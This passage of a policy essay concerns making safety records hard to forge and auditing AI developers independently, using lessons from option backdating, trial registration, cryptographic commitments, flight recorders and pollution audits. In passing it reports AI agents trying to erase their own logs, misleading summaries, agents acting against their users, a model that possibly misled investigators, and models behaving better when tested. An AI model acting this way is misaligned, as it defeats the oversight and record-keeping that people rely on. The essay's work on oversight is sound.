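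Customers cannot check internal safeguards either. They can find out whether ChatGPT refuses a request, but not whether anyone at OpenAI responds when an agent inside the company misbehaves. *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that METR tested this monitoring in a pilot exercise and found several new vulnerabilities. For such reasons, METR (2026) thinks periodic assessments of a whole company are more promising than tests of one model at its public release. The first attempt at such an assessment, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, covered agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with the companies' agreement.

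Testing a model later cannot show what its developer knew when it made a decision. If someone tested the invented developer's model in October and found that it gave a novice real help with a biological weapon, that would be good evidence that the model was already dangerous in April, provided the developer had not updated it since. But to learn what the executives knew on 10 April, outsiders would still need a record made at the time and some way to confirm its date.

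## Fixing the date of a record: deadlines, registration and sealed logs

Economists have measured false dates most thoroughly in the share options that American companies give executives. An option is a right to buy a share later at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day the company grants the option. In the 1990s and early 2000s, many companies looked back over recent weeks, found a day when the price had been low, and wrote that date on the grant. Economists could estimate how many companies did this without seeing their files, because share prices are public and show a pattern around dates picked with hindsight.

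### Dates picked with hindsight

Suppose a board decides on day 9 to grant its chief executive 100,000 options, after these invented prices:

| Trading day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share price | $50 | $47 | $44 | $42 | $40 | $43 | $46 | $48 | $50 |

An honest grant would carry the day 9 price of $50. If the board writes down day 5 instead, the executive can buy for $40 shares that already trade at $50, a paper gain of $1 million. The board could have set the price at $40 openly. But the company would then have had to report the discount as an expense and might have lost a tax deduction, as Heron and Lie explain in *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?*

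Anyone who later looks up the official date will see that the share price fell 20% before it and rose 25% after it. One such grant may be luck, but across thousands of honestly dated grants, the luck should cancel out. Heron and Lie instead found that, after adjusting for movements in the wider market, share prices at large companies between January 2000 and August 2002 fell by an average of 5.6% in the 30 trading days before a grant and rose by 3.7% in the 30 days after.

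Heron and Lie (2009), in *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated or Manipulated?*, turned this pattern into an estimate of how many grants were false. For each grant they subtracted the share's return in the 20 trading days before the date from its return in the 20 days after. If the date is honest, the difference is as likely to be negative as positive. They assumed that the difference is always positive for a manipulated grant. If a fraction *p* of grants are manipulated, the fraction with a negative difference is therefore

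*q* = (1 − *p*) / 2, so *p* = 1 − 2*q*

When 38.5% of the differences are negative, for example, the formula gives 23% manipulated.

The method also counts other tricks, such as granting options just before good news. Two checks suggest that these were rare. A company that reports a grant within a day can hardly backdate it but can still time it before good news, and the estimate for such grants was only 0.3%. For grants made on the same date every year, where the company has no choice of date, the estimate was 0.9%.

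### What the two-day rule changed

Until 29 August 2002, an executive could report a stock option grant up to 45 days after the end of the company's financial year, which might be more than a year after the grant. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) then began requiring a report within two business days of the grant. The estimates below cover unscheduled grants at the market price, where a company has a motive and an opportunity to pick the date.

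| Grants | Number | Estimated share manipulated |
|---|---|---|
| Before the two-day rule | 13,828 | 23.0% |
| After the rule | 6,494 | 10.0% |
| After the rule, filed on time | 5,002 | 7.0% |
| After the rule, filed late | 1,492 | 19.9% |

Some of the fall from 23% to 10% was probably due to changes other than the rule. The number of grants fell by 27% between 2001 and 2005. The internet bubble had burst, and investors watched executives more closely after Enron. In 2005 new accounting rules began requiring companies to record an expense even for options granted at the market price, which removed one of the main reasons for faking the date.

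Other changes during those years do not explain the gap between prompt and late filers, since both groups went through them. The price pattern disappeared for grants reported within a day and grew stronger as the delay increased. This is good evidence that prompt reporting prevents backdating, because a company that reports a grant to the SEC within a day of its stated date can't have backdated it by three weeks. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if the SEC forced late filers to file on time. Late filers chose to be late, and some of them presumably did so because they were backdating.

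The deadline helps an inspector even when companies ignore it. Backdating a grant by more than two days now meant filing visibly late, whereas before the rule a backdated grant looked like any other. After August 2002, 23% of all grants were filed late, compared with about 46% of manipulated grants on these estimates.

Finance professors Narayanan and Seyhun found that nearly a quarter of executives still missed the deadline for reporting option grants up to the end of 2004, and about 10% missed it by more than a month, according to the University of Michigan's *Executives continue to play dating games with stock options*. They calculated that a 30-day delay could raise the value of a grant of a million shares by about $1.2 million. Heron and Lie quote a lawyer who said that the SEC had not brought a case over late filing alone since 2001. Even so, the share of grants filed on time rose from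 66% in late 2002 to 87% in 2005.

Accident inquiries and enforcement cases don't show how many false records go uninvestigated, but these figures help estimate the number for option grants. By March 2007, 257 companies had announced a review of their option grants or come under official investigation. Heron and Lie estimate that 29.2% of the 7,774 companies in their data, or about 2,270, manipulated at least one grant to a top executive between 1996 and 2005. That is about nine times the number reviewed or investigated, and some of those 257 may have been innocent.

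### Closing the audit file

Audit files have a deadline too, but nobody outside the firm receives the file when it closes. Auditors now have 14 days to close it, down from 45, and must record a date, a name and a reason for anything they add later. The PCAOB also requires the file to show when staff completed each piece of work and when somebody reviewed it.

The 14-day limit is being phased in. For firms that audited more than 100 listed companies in 2024, it applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2024. Smaller firms got an extra year. A small firm whose clients use the calendar year will first have to meet the limit in early 2027, when it signs off the 2026 accounts. The regulator therefore cannot yet tell from its inspections what difference the limit makes at such firms.

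Other changes to the standard on audit files come into force on 15 December 2026. The Federal Register (2025) lists them with QC 1000, a new standard on how audit firms check the quality of their own work. The PCAOB (2026) relaxed parts of QC 1000 in September but did not relax the 14-day limit. The SEC approved the changes in November without moving the start date, as Prickett (2026) reports in *QC 1000 amendments approved a month before new accounting quality regulation comes into force*. Firms will have to keep their quality-control records for five years instead of seven.

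A shorter deadline gives an honest team less time to forget what it did, but it does less to stop a forger, because the file stays on the firm's own computers. For stock options, the SEC holds a copy of the report from the day it receives it, and the company can't change that date. An audit regulator could get much of the same protection without storing every file by using the fingerprints described below.

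### Registering a trial before it starts

Even when medical researchers date their records correctly, they can be tempted to decide, after seeing the results, which question the study was meant to answer.

Suppose a company tests a useless drug on heart patients. Under the usual test for statistical significance, the drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing to help on any one measure, such as deaths, strokes or blood pressure. If the researchers record 20 independent measures, the chance that the drug appears to help on at least one is about 40% (1 − 0.975^20). They can then report that measure as the purpose of the trial without publishing a single false number.

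Registration is meant to prevent this. Before the first patient joins, the researchers enter the trial in a public registry such as ClinicalTrials.gov and name the primary outcome, the main measure they will use to judge the treatment. A committee of leading medical journal editors made registration a condition of publication for trials that began enrolling patients after 1 July 2005.

Evidence for registration comes from *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015), which covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered before publication, and 17 of them found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. All 25 trials published from 2000 onwards had been registered before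 publication, and only 2 found such a benefit.

Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart disease. If their researchers had been free to choose which measure to report, between 12 and 14 of the 25 (48% to 56%) could have reported a success, close to the 57% in the earlier period. Seven of the 30 earlier papers did not identify a primary outcome.

Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. Newer trials might have compared drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos, which would make a benefit harder to find, but the share using placebos barely changed (60% before and 64% after). Industry funding should have made favourable results more likely. They gave more weight to the possibility that ordinary heart care had improved so much that new treatments had less to add. The institute had also become more involved in designing the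 trials. Because they had only 55 trials and so much had changed at once, they did not claim that registration caused the fall.

The timing of registration is another reason for caution. In the study, a trial counted as registered if its researchers had registered it before publication, even if that was years after it began. Eighteen of the 25 later trials started before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened to the public, so those 18 can't have been registered there at the outset. Late registration might still have restrained the researchers, since researchers choose a flattering outcome when they analyse the data, not when they enrol patients. But the study can't show that registering before the start makes a difference. It also can't separate the effect of registration from that of other changes over time, because none of the trials published before 2000 were registered and all of the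 later ones were.

### Trials that still register late

Twenty years after the journal editors' rule, late registration is still common. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities and with primary completion date from 2014 to 2017* found that 64% of the trials were registered on time, and that the share rose from 52% to 71% over the four years. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* found that of 362 trials published in journals on digestive and liver disease, 249 were registered on time, 63 late and 50 not at all.

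Some late registrations are nearly harmless. *Investigation of trial registration as part of a research integrity assessment of randomised controlled trials in COVID-19 evidence syntheses* found 39 trials that were registered late, 16 of them within 30 days of starting. A researcher who registers in the third week has probably seen few results. But 11 of the 39 were registered after the trial had finished, when the researchers could have seen all the results.

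Journals have not enforced their own rule well. Blanco, Loder and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ*, followed 176 trials that had reached the journal between 2019 and 2021 without proper registration. Among the 146 that were registered late, the median delay was 193 days. Most of the 176 were later published in other journals, 96 of them in journals that claimed to follow the editors' rule. When the BMJ asked authors on submission whether they had registered in advance, 60 of the 72 who answered for late trials wrongly said yes. Editors had already flagged these trials, so the proportion can't be generalized to all medical researchers, but it suggests that asking people whether their records are on time is unreliable.

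Researchers can also make a late registration look punctual. The registry sets the registration date, but the researchers enter the trial's start date and can edit it later. Holst and Carlisle (2024), in *Trials that turn from retrospectively registered to prospectively registered*, examined 11,908 trials registered in 2015. In 235 of them (2.0%), the researchers first gave a start date before the registration date, then moved it to the day of registration or later. Two-thirds of those changes came after the trial had ended. Some may be honest corrections. But of the 235 trials, 113 had a published paper, and none of those papers mentioned the change. Twelve stated that the trial had been registered in advance.

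Holst and Carlisle could find these cases only because the registry keeps every old version of an entry public. They wrote a program to collect 147,377 versions, far more than a journal editor would have had time to read. An outsider needs reliable dates for both the plan and the work to tell which came first, and trial registries provide one only for the plan.

### Sealing a test plan

AI developers could register their safety tests in the same way, with a plan that lists the model, the questions, the number of runs and the pass mark. Publishing the plan would often be unwise, because a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may contain dangerous material, and a developer could train the model to refuse exactly those questions.

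Cryptographers get round this with a commitment, which fixes the contents of a document on a known date without revealing them. It relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a widely used one, turns "hello" into a 64-character string beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello", with a capital, into one beginning 185f8db3. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, but nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the file.

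Our invented developer could use one for its March test as follows:

1. On 1 March it writes the test plan. The model will answer 200 questions once each, and it fails if it gets 20 or more right.
2. It adds a long random number to the end of the file. Without this, an outsider who guessed the wording could try every likely pass mark until one produced the right fingerprint.
3. It calculates the fingerprint and sends those 64 characters to a regulator, which notes that they arrived on 1 March. The regulator learns nothing about the test.
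4. It runs the test.
5. In July the regulator asks for the plan. The developer hands over the file, random number included, and the regulator calculates the fingerprint again. If it matches, the developer had that exact plan by 1 March.

If the developer changed the 20 to a 30 in June, the fingerprint would be completely different. To hide the change, the developer would have to find a second plan with the same fingerprint, and finding one by trial and error would take about 2^256 attempts, a number with 78 digits.

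The outsider can be a newspaper instead of a regulator. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta worked out how to date digital documents in this way in 1991. They later helped found a company that printed fingerprints in the classified advertisements of *The New York Times*, so a forger would have had to replace the copies of the newspaper in every library.

Hash functions do not stay secure for ever. In 2017 researchers made two different documents with the same fingerprint under the older SHA-1 function. Anyone who could do that with a current function could prepare a strict plan and a lenient one, lodge the fingerprint they share, and choose later which to present as the original. A developer that may need to prove a date ten years from now should use two unrelated functions, and lodge a new fingerprint of the file before either looks weak.

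### What a sealed plan leaves open

A regulator should worry about the ways of cheating a sealed plan that require no mathematics. For example, the developer could lodge ten plans, with pass marks of 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and in July open only the one that suits the result. The regulator can prevent this by accepting only one fingerprint for each test, or by numbering the plans and requiring the developer to open them all eventually. A developer that says it has lost a file should get no credit for having sealed it.

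The developer could also run the test in February, look at the results, and then write the plan. The date of 1 March would still be genuine, because a timestamp shows only that a document existed by a certain day, and the events it describes may have happened earlier. To rule out an earlier test, the regulator could supply part of the test after receiving the fingerprint, for example 50 new questions that nobody at the developer has seen.

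The same method can set an earliest date for any document. If the results file quotes a random number that a public service first broadcast at noon on 9 March, and the regulator receives the file's fingerprint on 10 March, the developer must have finished the file between those two times. The developer could still have copied older results into it.

Fixing a record's date does not make its contents true. If the employee who copied the previous model's assessment before the tests began had also sealed the copy, the developer would have a reliably dated assessment that was still unfounded.

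A developer could seal a blank file. Sealing makes it nearly impossible to forge the record later, so a developer that lodged the fingerprint of an empty page would have to admit the gap whenever anyone opened the file. In the invented example about waiting, writing up the March test loses the developer a net 90 hours, and admitting a gap to somebody who asks loses it 600. If outsiders open only one file in ten, the expected loss from a blank file is 60 hours, so the developer does better by writing nothing. Outsiders would have to open more than 15% of the files, chosen at random, before writing on time became the better choice.

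### Append-only logs and flight recorders

A sealed plan covers one document, but a developer that runs thousands of tests needs to fix the date and order of all of them. An append-only log does this by linking each entry to the one before.

Suppose the first entry records a test run on 8 March. The second entry records the next run and contains the fingerprint of the first. The third contains the fingerprint of the second, and so on. If somebody alters the first entry in June, its fingerprint no longer matches the one in the second entry. Changing the second entry to match alters its fingerprint too, so the forger has to rewrite every later entry.

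A developer that holds the only copy of a log can alter an entry and recalculate every later fingerprint in seconds, so somebody outside has to keep the latest one. A 64-character fingerprint sent each evening fixes the entire history up to that point, and a regulator could hold a year's worth for a large developer in a file smaller than a photograph. An audit firm could send its regulator the fingerprint of each file on the day the file closes. An inspector could then detect papers added before an inspection by recalculating the fingerprint.

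The web already depends on logs of this kind. Browsers use certificates to verify the identity of websites. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates, created false ones for Google and other sites. Engineers responded by designing public append-only logs of certificates, and since 2018 Google's Chrome browser has rejected new certificates that are missing from them. Website owners can search the logs to find false certificates for their sites, though the logs do not stop a company from issuing them.

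Logs are useful for safety tests because software can add an entry every time a test runs, whatever the result. If a developer ran a test 15 times and published only the best score, the log would contain all 15 runs. The developer could still keep the other 14 out of the log by running them on a machine that doesn't have one. An inspector could look for unlogged runs by comparing the log with the bills for computing time, which another company often issues.

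The log must also be out of reach of the models it describes. During the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's models sometimes tried to erase or alter their own message logs. An agent with the right password could delete a transcript, but it couldn't change a fingerprint that an outsider had received the night before. The outsider would know that something was missing but not what it contained, so fingerprints don't replace backup copies.

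The best-known automatic records come from aircraft. One recorder stores measurements such as speed, altitude and control positions, and another stores cockpit sound. Both run without anyone choosing what to record, and the crew cannot edit the recordings afterwards. AI developers have similar records in the transcripts that computers keep while a model works. Epoch AI used such transcripts to catch two agents' misleading summaries.

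Flight recorders also have gaps. The cockpit recorder on the Alaska Airlines flight that lost its door plug kept only the last two hours of sound, and it recorded over the accident because nobody switched it off in time after the landing. A longer recording would not have explained the missing bolts, because that mistake happened in a factory months earlier. Similarly, a complete set of transcripts would show what a model did in March, but investigators would need emails and minutes to find out what the executives had promised customers in February.

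### Uses in AI testing

Companies have begun to apply some of these tools to AI. In April 2025 Google, the chipmaker Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer released the first stable version of a free program for signing AI models. It computes a fingerprint of the files that make up a model, signs it and can record the signature in a public append-only log. Its main purpose is to let users check that nobody has tampered with a model they download. It could also help identify which version of a model a safety report describes, which matters because outside testers sometimes receive an earlier version than the one released.

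In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) at the University of Cambridge proposed running safety tests inside a protected area of a processor, which even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The developer supplies the model and the auditor supplies the test questions, and neither sees the other's input. The hardware then signs a statement that this model produced this score on this test. They built a prototype and tried it on Llama 3.1, a model that Meta lets anyone download.

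Such a statement is much harder to fake than a paragraph in a system card, and the auditor gets it without holding a copy of the model. But the auditor has to trust the maker of the processor. The statement also covers only one run, so a developer could obtain 15 signed scores and publish the best unless it had to disclose the rest in a log. The score is only as informative as the test, and a model that recognises a safety test and behaves better during it would still receive a validly signed score.

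As a simpler step, a developer could immediately start sending an outside tester the fingerprint of each dangerous-capability test plan before the tests begin. METR recorded when it received GPT-5, and noting a fingerprint as well would take almost no extra effort. Developers could seal their internal notes on safety rules in the same way, which would have given OpenAI dated evidence in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Opening the files takes more work, because someone with no stake in the release has to choose which ones to open, understand them and be free to report what is missing.

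## Changing who checks: auditors, investigators and staff who report

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, so an auditor who reported high pollution could lose the client. AI developers also choose their outside testers. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed how auditors were chosen and paid at some factories for two years, then measured how truthful the auditors' reports became and whether the factories polluted less (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

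### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 Gujarat's most polluting plants had needed a yearly audit. An auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and water, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. The regulator could strike off a dishonest auditor, and no firm was allowed to audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that cost about 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

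The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that needed an audit by a private firm. The researchers chose 233 at random for a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
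- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

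Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system, without telling the auditors. At these plants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance with the limit. For particulate matter, auditors had reported that 7% of plants broke the limit, when 59% did. They had reported nearly three-quarters of plants as just below the limit, but the back-checks found only 19% there.

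Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a false pass. The plants they audited cut pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations relative to plants under the old system. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

Auditors were probably responsible for most of the false passes under the old system. Some might have been honest readings, because plants knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their filters specially for the visit, whereas back-checks were unannounced. But plants under the new system also knew the audit dates, and their auditors reported far fewer false passes.

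In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems. The researchers compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that they were more truthful under the new one. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. This suggests that a regulator can't solve the problem just by licensing auditors, since firms with the same licence wrote good reports for some plants and bad ones for others.

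The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Testing every combination would have required 16 groups of about 30 plants each. The parts also probably depend on one another. Higher pay alone might enrich a dishonest auditor. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still help auditors win business, even with back-checks. The researchers found some evidence that the accuracy bonus had a separate benefit, but that evidence did not come from random assignment. A government that copies only one part may not get the same result.

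The Gujarat government officially adopted the reforms in January 2015, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues, but this doesn't show that the reforms kept working. During the experiment, the researchers assigned the auditors and raised the money for the pool. A permanent scheme needs somebody to keep doing both, and it gives plants more time to find ways to influence the auditors. But an auditor who expects to stay in the scheme for years has more to lose by cheating.

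### Assigning, paying and back-checking an AI evaluator

A regulator could keep a list of qualified AI testers and pick one at random for each developer. Our invented developer would then not know in February who would test its model in March. With only a few organisations on the list, though, it could try to stay on good terms with all of them.

Developers could pay into a pool, perhaps in proportion to the computing power they use, and the regulator could pay testers a fixed fee from it. Ending direct payment is not enough on its own, because testers who depend on developers for future invitations still have a reason to avoid displeasing them. METR and Redwood Research, the two groups that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, took no payment from OpenAI. Yet METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) acknowledges that worry about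 discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future affected judgment calls during drafting and redaction, though the investigators stood by their conclusions.

In a back-check, a second team would rerun a random selection of the tests. It would need the exact version of the model, the same safeguards and amount of computing power, the questions, and the first team's transcripts. This is easier in one way than checking a factory, because a developer can store a model unchanged for months. But the model's answers still vary by chance. If the first team found 10 dangerous answers to 500 questions and the second found 14, that would be no reason to accuse the first team of lying, but if the second found 50, the first team would need to explain the difference.

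The regulator would also need to check a higher proportion than in Gujarat. An auditor there who falsified ten readings had about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of having at least one of them back-checked. At the same rate, a tester who falsified one AI safety report a year would have only a 20% chance of having it back-checked. There are so few leading developers that a regulator could back-check part of every report.

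Tying pay to accuracy works only if the second team can measure the right answer. It can rerun a test to check the score, but it cannot measure whether the risk from a model is "low". Paying testers a bonus for accuracy on that kind of judgment would reward them for agreeing with each other.

The closest thing to a back-check in current practice is when outsiders attack a developer's internal monitoring, as METR did at OpenAI. METR reports that a staff member also spent three weeks doing this at Anthropic and found new weaknesses there too. The testers examined the safeguard itself, so they didn't have to trust the company's description of it, but they still depended on the company to give them access.

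### Plans for AI auditors in 2026

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, launched AVERI, an institute to promote outside audits of AI developers, in January 2026 (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). AVERI had raised $7.5 million, according to The Decoder, including money from AI company employees who Brundage said "know where the bodies are buried".

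In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to examine a whole company, including the models it uses only internally, its governance records and how it allocates its computing power. They propose four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and the highest would let an auditor rule out any significant deception by the company. They think neither of the top two levels is feasible yet, so by their account an auditor today can't be sure of catching a developer determined to deceive.

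They also propose a body modelled on the PCAOB to inspect the auditors, and standard contract terms to stop developers from seeking out lenient auditors. They call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

Lawmakers have so far concentrated on who may audit. In July Illinois became the first state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor, with yearly audits from 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers must give the auditor access to all necessary materials (DLA Piper, 2026). Under a draft federal bill, the government would license the auditors, but developers would still hire them.

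California's SB 813, signed in September, requires a state agency to set the criteria for official AI verifiers by 2028, but companies don't have to use one. The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) allows a verifier to accept a market-rate fee from the company it assesses if the fee doesn't depend on the result. A companion law requires a public registry of AI auditors by 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

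Gujarat licensed its auditors under the old system, but they still wrote false reports. California's ban on fees that depend on the result would prevent the crudest deals, but a verifier could still hope that a favourable report would lead to more work. SB 813 also makes an audit that follows a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. That gives a developer another reason to want a favourable report, and the developer is still free to choose who writes it.

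Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies with the same access as employees and a right to publish, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026). That right would remove the veto that Anthropic held over METR's review of its risk report. The evaluators' daily contact with staff is more of a worry, because someone who works beside the safety team for a year may come to see the model as the team does. Rotating evaluators regularly would help, as would back-checks by people who work elsewhere.

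### Secrecy, cost and the shortage of auditors

Developers have good reasons to keep some records secret, such as the details of bioweapon tests. Outsiders can also leak or lose what they are given. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Brundage and colleagues suggest that only some members of an audit team should see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The board and sometimes a regulator would read the full report, and the public would read a redacted one. SB 813 usefully requires verifiers that remove something from the annual reports they must file about themselves to describe and justify the omission, and to keep the original for five years.

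The cost of AI investigations is easier to deal with. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face investigators used about $400,000 worth of AI services, which OpenAI supplied free. That is a lot for one incident, but it is less than 1% of the roughly $71 million in commitments that METR had raised in six months. A central fund could pay such bills, so that investigators wouldn't have to accept gifts from the company they are investigating.

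Skilled people are scarcer. Three investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts to analyse, so they delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the break-in. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, called the result a "slop-vestigation". The model made several errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

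The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group, opposed SB 813 partly because it thought the bill did too little to ensure that verifiers would be competent. BSA (2026) argued that methods for auditing AI are still developing and that the bill required no minimum experience from a verifier. This concern is reasonable, because an official title could lead customers to trust an incompetent verifier, just as QinetiQ's approval lent credibility to the Nimrod safety case. But BSA would rely on companies' own risk management and impact assessments, which are also records that somebody needs to check. OpenAI, a BSA member, supported the bill.

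### Investigators who don't need an invitation

American aviation separates three jobs. Airlines fly the aircraft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates them, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that without this separation, companies tend to suppress incident reports or regulators tend to politicise them. The NTSB can demand documents and testimony. Manufacturers' engineers help with the technical work, but the board writes the findings, so it was free to criticise the FAA's oversight as well as Boeing after the door plug came off the Alaska Airlines flight. People suing for damages can't use the board's report as evidence, which gives witnesses a little less reason to keep quiet.

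The United States has no such body for AI. Two experts said in remarks published by Common Dreams that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the Hugging Face incident had done so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They called for a federal investigator with the power to compel documents and testimony.

A month before its report on the break-in came out, METR published a list of what a thorough outside investigation would need. The Decoder summarised the list in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The actual investigation fell well short of the list.

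| | What METR proposed in July | What the investigators had |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks or months | Six days at OpenAI's offices |
| Records | Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, with some activity missing, and more than 70,000 messages and files |
| Staff | Interviews | Answers to questions |
| Training | Searches of the training data | Earlier incidents during training were outside the scope |

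OpenAI extended the investigators' visit from two days to six and supplied more transcripts after they complained of gaps. But it also chose the dates they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and limited them to thirty direct quotations from the models' reasoning. It could remove any non-public information from their report except the general terms of the work. The investigators stated at the top of the report that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

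These limits made it hard to establish what OpenAI's staff had known. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July both fell within the agreed dates, but the investigators saw only one transcript from before the message board was wiped on 6 July, and none of the board's messages from the preceding ten days. They relied on OpenAI's assurance that nothing critical was missing. Their scope also excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. They could therefore report a good deal about the models' behaviour but very little about the company's. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI, among other questions, whether it had restricted the investigators' access to information.

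Access to the model will also shape any future investigation. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) gives a worked example in which three parties investigate the same incident. The company that made the model can look inside it, the business using the model has partial access, and the regulator, which knows least, can study it only from outside. The three can reach different conclusions even if none of them is lying.

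### Near misses and admitted gaps

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The following year, the FAA set up a scheme for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, began collecting the reports instead. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can normally avoid a fine or suspension. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, and a pilot found to have broken the rules in the previous five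 years can't use it.

Nobody can use these reports to measure how common a mistake is, because pilots choose whether to send them, but the reports can reveal a hazard before it kills someone. AI developers have plenty of incidents they could report to a similar scheme. METR's study of agents inside four companies documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. A developer could have reported an event like OpenAI's alert of 27 June to a neutral body while it was still a near miss.

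Aviation's conditions also suggest how to treat a missing safety record. The penalty for admitting a gap should be lighter than the penalty for concealing one, because an admitted gap does less damage. A regulator that knows the March test notes are missing can ask for another test, but one that receives forged notes will rely on them. If the penalties were the same, a developer with a missing record would gain nothing by admitting it.

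Reducing the penalty modestly won't persuade many developers to come forward before anyone asks. In the invented example about waiting, a developer that keeps quiet loses only 43 hours on average, because a request is unlikely, so it will volunteer the gap only if it would lose even less by doing so. A complete amnesty would let the developer skip the record and then confess without penalty. The aviation scheme avoids this by protecting only prompt reports of honest mistakes and by excluding repeat offenders. A safety regulator could do the same, and penalize a gap more heavily if the developer admits it only after a request. It should also make sure that forgery remains the developer's worst option at every stage.

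### Staff who report

Some false records look sound to everybody except the people who know how they were made. Dinesh Thakur, a manager at the Indian drug company Ranbaxy, discovered that the company had been fabricating test data. He resigned in 2005 and went to the US Food and Drug Administration. Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty in 2013, and the company agreed to pay $500 million. Among other things, it admitted giving the agency false dates for tests of how well its drugs kept in storage. It had run some of these tests weeks or months later than it reported, and had run tests that were supposed to be months apart within a few days of each other.

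Thakur received about $48 million under an American law that rewards people who expose fraud against the government, but he had to wait eight years. Staff at AI companies often have a large share of their wealth tied up in their employer's stock. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to cancel the vested equity of departing staff who would not agree never to criticise the company. OpenAI said it had never used this power, and it released former employees from the promise. Until then, anyone who left had a strong financial reason to stay silent.

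Traditional whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, but many worrying decisions at AI companies are legal. Newer state laws go further. Illinois's law provides confidential channels and protection for employees who raise AI safety concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, but it does not take effect until January 2027. Even a good law usually helps only after the employer has retaliated, and an employee who wins in court may still struggle to find another job in such a small industry. It is also hard for employees to stay anonymous when they report something that only a few people knew about.

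So far, AI employees have mostly exposed a general pattern rather than a particular false record. Senator Blumenthal's letter quotes an OpenAI employee who told Time magazine that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". David Robinson published his criticisms of OpenAI only after he had resigned. Such accounts are hard to verify, and a disgruntled employee can be wrong or unfair. An employee who names a file, a date and the people who saw the file can be much more useful, provided somebody has the authority to obtain it.

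## What the law requires AI developers to write, and when

At the end of September 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena over the Hugging Face break-in, and in November he sued the company. A subpoena lets him demand internal files that developers don't have to publish. SB 53, California's safety law for AI developers, did not require OpenAI to tell anyone about the break-in.

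New York and Illinois have passed laws modelled on SB 53, and the European Union has its AI Act. The US federal government relies on a voluntary arrangement.

### The rules side by side

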